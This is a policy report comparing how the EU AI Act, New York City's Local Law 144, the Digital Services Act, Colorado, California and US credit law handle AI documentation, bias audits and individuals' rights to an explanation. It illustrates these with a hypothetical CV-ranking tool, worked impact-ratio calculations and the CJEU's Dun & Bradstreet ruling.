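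The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires the provider to make public. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its standard form marks each item of information as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Developers that sign the transparency chapter agree to keep the form up to date, store old versions for ten years, and normally answer requests for further information from companies building on the model within 14 days. Developers that sign a separate chapter on models with systemic risk agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's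 risks and safeguards. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

The documents should describe the type and origin of the training data, but they don't include the data. The vendor would still have to test for itself whether the model gives a CV a lower score with a woman's name at the top.

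### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law addresses the problem of changing versions by requiring both developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years from each decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). These records include version identifiers, change logs and notes of material changes to safeguards. Developers must also give deployers technical documentation if they intend their product for decisions the law covers. But the legislature dropped impact assessments, so nobody has to study in advance whom the tool might harm.

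California puts that task on the business using the software. An employer covered by the state's privacy regulations must carry out a risk assessment before it lets a ranking tool replace human judgement. It must describe the tool's logic and limitations, say how it will use the output, and weigh the benefits against harms such as discrimination. A vendor covered by the regulations must give the employer any facts it has that the assessment requires. If the employer was using the tool before 2026, it has until 31 December 2027 to finish the assessment.

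The California Privacy Protection Agency will at first receive only summary information, such as the number of assessments a business has done, with an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can require the business to provide the full assessment within 30 days, but applicants can't.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum retention | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
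| EU technical file | Vendor | 10 years after the tool goes on sale | Regulators; equality bodies through them |
| EU logs | Vendor and employer, for the logs each controls | 6 months | The company that controls them; regulators |
| EU instructions for use | Vendor | 10 years, as part of the technical file | Employer, regulators and public |
| EU database entry | European Commission | No fixed period | Public |
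| EU incident report | Authority that receives it | No fixed period | Regulators |
| General-purpose model documents | Model provider | 10 years under the code of practice | AI Office and national authorities; a separate set for companies building on the model |
| Colorado compliance records | Developer and deployer | 3 years from each decision | The company that keeps them; developers share technical documentation with deployers |
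| California risk assessment | Business using the software | 5 years, or as long as the use continues if longer | Privacy agency and attorney general on request |

### Who holds the evidence?

The employer makes the hiring decision and has to defend it, often without the necessary evidence. Jankov and Piernot attribute this to the number of companies involved in a single result. The employer has the CVs, the ranks and its recruiters' notes, while the vendor has the test results and the update history. The company that supplies the language model knows when it changed versions, and a cloud provider may store some of the logs. An employer that asks why applicant 640 ranked so low may find that the vendor doesn't know either, because its supplier has since changed the model.

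The AI Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and its model supplier, which the vendor can rely on, but it gives the employer no equivalent right against the vendor. The employer gets the instructions and the logs under its own control, and has to bargain for anything else, such as notice of model changes, test results for men and women, and a commitment to keep logs for several years. A company with 50,000 employees may get these terms, but a restaurant with 20 will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Courts can sometimes order a company to disclose evidence, but only after someone has sued, and by then the logs may be gone.

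### How good is the documentation?

Developers documented their models voluntarily long before the AI Act. In 2019 researchers, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards", short reports on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Many companies now publish model cards or longer technical reports, but their quality varies greatly.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models, on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build each company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed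 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing on the five indicators about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Only four evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

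The average had been 58 in 2024, but the decline is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, and half as many companies submitted reports as in the previous year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which is probably too large a drop to be due entirely to the new criteria.

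The index also does not show whether the AI Act works. It covers the models that companies considered their main ones in May 2025, before the Act's duties on such models began. Companies that signed the code of practice scored slightly higher than others, but they may have been more open to begin with. The index scores companies on what they tell the public, whereas most documents under Article 53 go to regulators and business customers, so a company could score 14 and still have a complete file ready for the AI Office.

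Business customers may be a stronger influence. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these buyers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This is encouraging for the vendor of a ranking tool, which is one of these buyers. However, Amazon scored only 39, and the researchers class it as business-focused too.

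Publishing a model doesn't guarantee good documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models described as open and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone who downloads one of these models can test it, but can't tell from the published material what data it was trained on.

### Paperwork or evidence?

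Critics of documentation duties say that companies can satisfy them without making anything safer. The vendor of a ranking tool writes its own file and carries out its own conformity assessment, and perhaps no outsider will ever open the file. The duties are also costly, although the EU blamed the unexpectedly heavy burden of compliance on delays in standards and supervision rather than on the documents themselves.

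The transparency index gives the critics some support. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Even published information can be hard for specialists to find, and a small employer choosing a hiring tool will overlook more than they do. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, the researchers had an AI agent search for information, and it found relevant material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company.

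Defenders reply, with slight exaggeration, that nobody can audit a system or win a case about it without records. The real hiring system that rejected women over 54 came to light without them, after an applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. But that system applied a crude age limit. Applicant 640 can't detect a penalty for career breaks this way, because her rank also depends on 999 other people and the vendor may have updated the tool since she applied. She, or a regulator acting for her, would need the other rankings, the version number and the vendor's tests.

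Records also make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a problem. A vendor can't do so after signing a report that shows a career break lowers an applicant's ranking by 80 places. That risk could discourage companies from looking for problems, and Wan and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason developers publish less about risks than about capabilities. A duty to test, like the one in the AI Act, is therefore more useful than a duty to disclose whatever tests a company has done.

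The objection is strongest against long descriptions that nobody checks and weakest against version numbers, rankings and test results for different groups, which are inexpensive to store and useful to an investigator. Colorado requires companies to keep version histories for three years but doesn't require them to test for bias. The AI Act requires bias testing but lets companies delete the logs after six months.

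## Who must audit an AI system, and how independent is the audit?

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool decides for itself whether the tool meets the legal requirements. New York City requires a yearly bias audit by an outside auditor, but the employer or vendor chooses and pays that auditor. The EU sets stricter independence rules for audits of the largest online platforms. Most of the evidence on how AI audits work in practice comes from New York, where researchers found few published audits and the city rarely enforced the law in its first two years.

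### Who does the checking?

A vendor's own engineers can test whether its ranking tool treats men and women alike. They know the tool, have the data and can fix a fault quickly, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. An audit firm is more independent, although its client pays the fee and often decides what the firm can see. A regulator doesn't depend on the vendor for income and can demand records, but it has few staff and may hear of a tool only when someone complains.

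Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. If an external audit takes place after launch, though, the tool may keep harming people until the vendor reads the findings and fixes the fault.

A review can be called an audit without being thorough. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), American and European rules often don't make clear what auditing an AI system means. New York specified one calculation in detail but said little about what the auditor may inspect and attached no consequence to a bad result.

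### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider assess its own system for every use in Annex III except biometrics. For the ranking tool, the vendor must:

- check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
- examine the technical file to see whether the tool meets them too;
- confirm that it designed the tool, and will monitor it, as the file describes.

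The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. No outsider has to read the file before an employer starts using the tool. The vendor must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

Some biometric systems, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. The provider can avoid this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, covering the Act's requirements. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file, and can ask for the training data or carry out its own tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements.

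A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, but the provider chooses and pays it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment that product safety law already requires.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards, with an original deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a company's AI management does not create that presumption.

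A face recognition provider with no standard to follow must go to a notified body, so late standards mean more work for those bodies. The hiring tool's vendor may assess itself with or without a standard, but without one it has to work out what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers relied on self-assessment and limited the role of professional certifiers at first because certifiers had experience of product safety but little of the risks in areas such as hiring. The Commission can later extend the notified-body requirement to hiring tools and other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

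### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software in July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must at least test for disparate impact, which here means that a tool favours one sex, race or ethnic group over another, intentionally or not.

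An employer may not use a covered tool unless an auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if the employer offers one, but it doesn't have to.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. The employer in the hiring example is covered if the job is based at a New York office, because it rejects the 900 based on the ranking alone. Another employer could use the same tool as one of three equally weighted criteria and fall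 outside the law.

These duties apply to the employer, although most lease their tools. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for, or have a significant financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that uses the tool. In practice, neither the auditor's fee nor the hope of being hired again next year counts as such an interest.

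### Working out the impact ratio

The city's central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for the job, and the tool puts 72 men and 28 women in the top 100:

| Group | Applicants | In the top 100 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 72 | 12% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 28 | 7% | 0.58 |

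The tool selects women 58% as often as men. If it were equally likely to pick men and women, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 100.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, is that a ratio below 0.8 deserves further investigation. With the same applicants and 100 places, the tool would have to select at least 35 women to reach 0.8. A lower ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, and a higher one does not rule it out.

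Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. The department says the law requires no specific action based on the results, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. One example in the department's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool.

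The rule uses a different calculation for tools that score applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, then divides each share by the highest one. Suppose the top 500 of the 1,000 applicants include 310 men and 190 women. The rates are 51.7% and 47.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.92. This looks acceptable even though the same ranking looks bad at the employer's cut-off of 100, because the measure ignores how far above the median anyone ranks.

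In their paper *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) compared the median test with other measures on theoretical examples. They argued that the test cannot reliably detect bias, because two groups can have similar shares above the median and still differ greatly elsewhere. The problem is serious for popular jobs, where only applicants near the top have a chance. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a company that audits automated hiring tools.

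It is debatable which calculation applies to the ranking tool, because its ranking looks like a score but the employer uses it to select people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies a related gap in the rules, which don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An auditor who examines only the tool might report 0.92, while one who also examines the employer's cut-off would report 0.58.

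### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool recognises good candidates. A tool that picked people at random would score close to 1.00 if enough people applied. The ratio also doesn't identify the cause of a disparity. In the hiring example, a ratio of 0.58 shows that women reach the top 100 at a lower rate than men, but not that the tool penalises career breaks, and the audit doesn't have to compare mothers with other women.

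The law also does not require a comparison by age or disability, so the actual hiring system that rejected older applicants could have had a good ratio for sex and race.

Auditors must calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately, which can reveal a bias against, say, Black women that doesn't show up in the broader figures. But these combined groups can be very small. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data (here, fewer than 20 of the 1,000 applicants), but the published summary must still include the group's size and selection rate.

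When applicants don't state their sex or race, auditors must not guess it from a name or address. If 400 of the 1,000 applicants don't state their sex, auditors calculate the ratio for sex from the other 600, and the summary must include the number of applicants left out.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs, as long as it contributes its own records. If one employer's ratio is 0.58 and those of 19 larger employers are around 0.95, the combined ratio could look good. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on other companies' data alone. When there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where the test data came from.

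Some auditors do more than the law requires. The framework in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds reviews of a company's governance and risk assessment to the calculation, because its designers think numbers alone can't capture or prevent discrimination. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also found the law limited, after collecting audits and building software to produce them. They list the reliability of the data, the demographic groups covered and the choice of metrics among the problems other cities should address. Both researchers work for an audit company, Eticas.ai, so they have an interest in broader audits, but the rule does leave these points open.

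### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), the largest study of how employers responded to the law, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each company. After checks by the researchers, the results were:

| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice about the tool |
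|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the others did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

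The researchers also contacted the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. Stopping might protect applicants from a biased tool, or it might leave them exposed to bias from human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit.

The sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates and from well-known internship providers, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first months, when employers were still looking for auditors. Even so, the students' difficulties matter, because the law relies on applicants finding the reports and deciding whether to apply. In searches that found no audit report, the students clicked through an average of 19 pages.

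The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that figure. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The Cornell team also knew of one employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

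Employers have a good reason to withhold bad results. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.58 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Lawyers may therefore advise employers that breaking the audit law is safer than complying. The study can't prove that this happened often, but selective publication would explain the gap between the reports and the auditors' experience better than nearly every tool being fair.

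### The state's audit of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had little preparation for enforcing the law. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had not received many complaints.

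In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

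The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so they were probably among the more compliant, and the check couldn't detect employers that had ignored the law altogether.

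City officials could have asked the Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help but rarely did. They relied mainly on complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power and seldom used it. To complain, the woman ranked 640th would need to know that the employer used a tool, that the law covered it, and that nobody had audited it.

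The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

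Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority and that the department has gained staff, money and a research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Its evidence for stricter enforcement is the department's greater capacity and its activity in areas such as pricing and subscriptions, not a record of penalties under the law.

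Other American legislatures have been reluctant to copy the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to tell employees when they use it. Connecticut's new law, whose rules on hiring tools start in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. This gives Connecticut employers a reason to test their tools, while employers in New York have a reason to hide the results.

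### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers LinkedIn, which recommends jobs to its members, but not the ranking tool. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to fundamental rights.

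As in New York, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but the independence rules are stricter. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same auditor may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

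If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the audit report must recommend improvements. Within a month, the company must adopt a second report explaining how it will carry them out or why it won't. It must later publish both reports, but it can remove confidential information. The European Commission receives the full versions and can investigate the company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

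Platforms published the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. Large accounting firms, including EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out many of these audits. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but leaves the auditor to judge how much a platform must do to meet that standard. It has no equivalent of the impact ratio that New York's auditors calculate, which is precise but covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

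### Outside testing of frontier models

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable, or "frontier", models. These evaluations must include deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, but developers may carry them out themselves. The AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the developer has not given it enough information.

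Developers that sign the systemic-risk chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by stating that no outsider took part, so the law puts some reputational pressure on developers to use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to.

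| System | Who checks it | Who chooses the checker | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools under the AI Act | The provider | Nobody; the provider does the work | The provider may not sell the tool until it complies |
| Biometric systems under the AI Act, where the provider has not fully applied standards | A notified body, or an authority for police and migration systems | The provider, except for police and migration systems | No certificate, so no sale |
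| Hiring tools under Local Law 144 | An outside auditor | The employer or vendor | Nothing under this law |
| Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act | An outside auditor | The platform | The platform must respond to recommendations; the Commission can investigate |
| Models with systemic risk under the AI Act | The developer, plus outside evaluators if it has signed the code | The developer | The AI Office can demand changes or restrict the model |

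### Can an auditor paid by the audited be independent?

Critics of paid audits say that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which outside auditors reported false data. One of the studies, by Duflo and colleagues (2013), was an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

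New York auditors of hiring tools have less reason to falsify figures than auditors in Gujarat did, because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, whereas the Gujarat plants had a legal limit to meet. A New York auditor can still please a client lawfully by choosing a favourable period, pooling data from fairer employers or using the median test. The client can also withhold an unfavourable report, even if the auditor was honest. In New York, employers' control over publication may therefore do more damage than auditors' dependence on client fees.

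Supporters of paid audits point out that public agencies often can't do the work themselves. Mayuga's department had neither the expertise nor the money to test thousands of hiring tools. Private auditors can gain expertise by working for many clients, and companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts. But investors want those accounts to be accurate because their money is at risk. An employer that buys a bias audit mainly to satisfy the law may prefer the cheapest and least inquisitive auditor.

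The Gujarat method is the best-tested remedy, although the experiment changed several things at once and doesn't show which mattered most. A city could apply it by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of the audits. It would need a body competent to run the system, which New York did not have in 2023. Licensing would be cheaper and would keep out unqualified firms, but a licensed auditor can still want to be hired again. The Digital Services Act's limits on providing other services to the client and on long audit relationships only partly reduce that motive, because an auditor can still earn fees from the same client for up to ten years.

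An auditor's independence is of little use without enough information about the system. In New York City, the employer hires the auditor, but the vendor holds the training data and the model. The auditor may therefore have only the outcomes, which don't show why a system ranks women lower. Requiring vendors to give auditors access would help, but the city could not easily do this because it has authority over local employers and not over software companies based elsewhere.

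Frequent updates create a further difficulty, because a tool audited in January and updated in February can run for 11 months on results from an older version. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that occasional document-based audits cannot keep pace with AI agents, and propose continuous automated checks instead. Their evidence that this works is limited. They compared 13 frameworks using a benchmark they designed themselves, rated their own as ready, and tried it on one product. A simpler version for the ranking tool would be to recalculate the ratio after every hiring round and every software update.

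To deal with null compliance, the law could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, and the city could keep all the audits in one public register. Anyone could then see that a missing report was a violation. Some employers would still prefer a fine to publishing a ratio of 0.58. A "safe harbour" limiting the use of published audits as evidence in court would give them less reason to hide the result, but it would also take that evidence away from the women the tool had ranked too low.

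## What explanation is owed to a person affected by a decision?

An applicant who gets a rejection email may want to know whether software helped reject her, how that software works, and why it ranked her 640th. People call all three answers an explanation, but an employer can give one without the others. EU data protection law entitles her to all three if nobody read her CV. The AI Act will give a narrower right to applicants whose CVs were read by a recruiter. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, but most employers don't have to give reasons for rejecting an applicant.

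### Notice, general account and reasons

In a notice, the employer tells the applicant that it ranks CVs with software. A general account describes how the tool treats all applicants, for instance that it compares each CV with those of past employees who were promoted. The reasons for one decision apply only to her, for instance that a two-year career break lowered her ranking by 550 places. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls the general account a "global" explanation and the reasons for one result a "local" one.

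Without a notice, the applicant doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A general account of how the system ranks applicants could help a trade union or a lawyer spot a suspicious criterion, but it can mislead an individual. If only 3% of applicants have a career break, breaks will barely affect the rankings overall, yet a break may be the only reason she missed the top 100. She needs the reasons for her own result to decide whether to correct an error, apply again or sue.

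The GDPR requires organisations that make solely automated decisions to say so when they collect someone's data. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can't charge a fee. Only the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself, refers to an explanation of the individual decision, so lawyers argued for years about whether Article 15 required more than a general account.

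### A refused phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The court's earlier SCHUFA ruling had treated credit scores as automated decisions when others rely on them heavily. But as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, that ruling did not determine how much people could find out about their scores.

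CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment of her. The company went to court, arguing that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

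That decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought the company had said enough. She then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
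- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had sent her showed very good credit, yet she had been refused based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

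The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and an organisation can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse one. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

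Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it had sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

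Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that Austria could not decide this in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see.

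This is a workable compromise, since an official can read a formula without disclosing it to competitors. But CK has to trust the official's judgement, and she gained no general right to the comparison scores that would have let her test the company's account herself. The CJEU interpreted the law but left the Austrian court to apply it to her case, more than five years after the decision she was trying to enforce.

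The employer in the hiring example would owe the same kind of explanation to the 900 applicants whose CVs nobody read. It could not reply that the tool is too complicated to explain. If the vendor objects that its scoring method is secret, the employer should send the method to the authority or court, although it can send only what the vendor has given it.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

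Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, whether or not the decision was solely automated. It can therefore cover the 100 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". An employer might tell an applicant that the tool ranked her 85th, that the recruiter saw that rank when reading her CV, and that she lacked a required qualification.

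The right has several limits:

- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
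- Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right.

A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the last limit means Article 86 may add little to the GDPR in practice. That is probably true when software decides alone. But when a person makes the final decision after seeing a score, the GDPR right often doesn't apply, and Article 86 provides a right to an explanation instead.

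Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive provides its own right. If a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated means, Article 18(8) of the directive lets the consumer demand a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Since Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right, a court might still use it to fill gaps in the directive.

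The AI Act also sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 86. National governments must set the penalties, so the penalty for ignoring an applicant's request may vary by country.

It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies, but read literally, the Act has provided it since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives that date as when the Act became generally applicable. The postponement of the high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives the same date, but it predates the postponement.

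Two other provisions suggest that applicants will have to wait. Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed part, so a hiring tool arguably can't be a "high-risk AI system" until December 2027. Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because, in the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it exempts older systems from the whole Act apart from the bans, so they seem to be exempt from Article 86 too. Every ranking tool now in use went on sale before the high-risk rules start, so an applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably lose. If a private employer keeps using an old tool with an unchanged design, its applicants may never gain the right.

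### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules require a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. This adverse-action notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. These requirements apply whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision.

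"You did not reach our minimum score" is not a sufficient reason. If the lender used a scoring system, it must name factors that the system actually scored, including every main one, even if the connection with creditworthiness looks odd. The official commentary on the rules advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows brief reasons, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

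In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, stated that they contain no exception for algorithms too complex to explain. A lender can't lawfully use a model if it can't identify the reasons for the resulting decisions. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But the lender doesn't have to say that it used AI or describe how its model works.

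No general federal law gives job applicants a similar right. The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest. Before rejecting an applicant because of a "consumer report", such as a background check, an employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring software company Eightfold, arguing that its assessments of candidates are consumer reports. If courts accept this argument, applicant 640 could see her assessment before the employer rejected her and dispute errors in it.

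### State laws, the United Kingdom and South Korea

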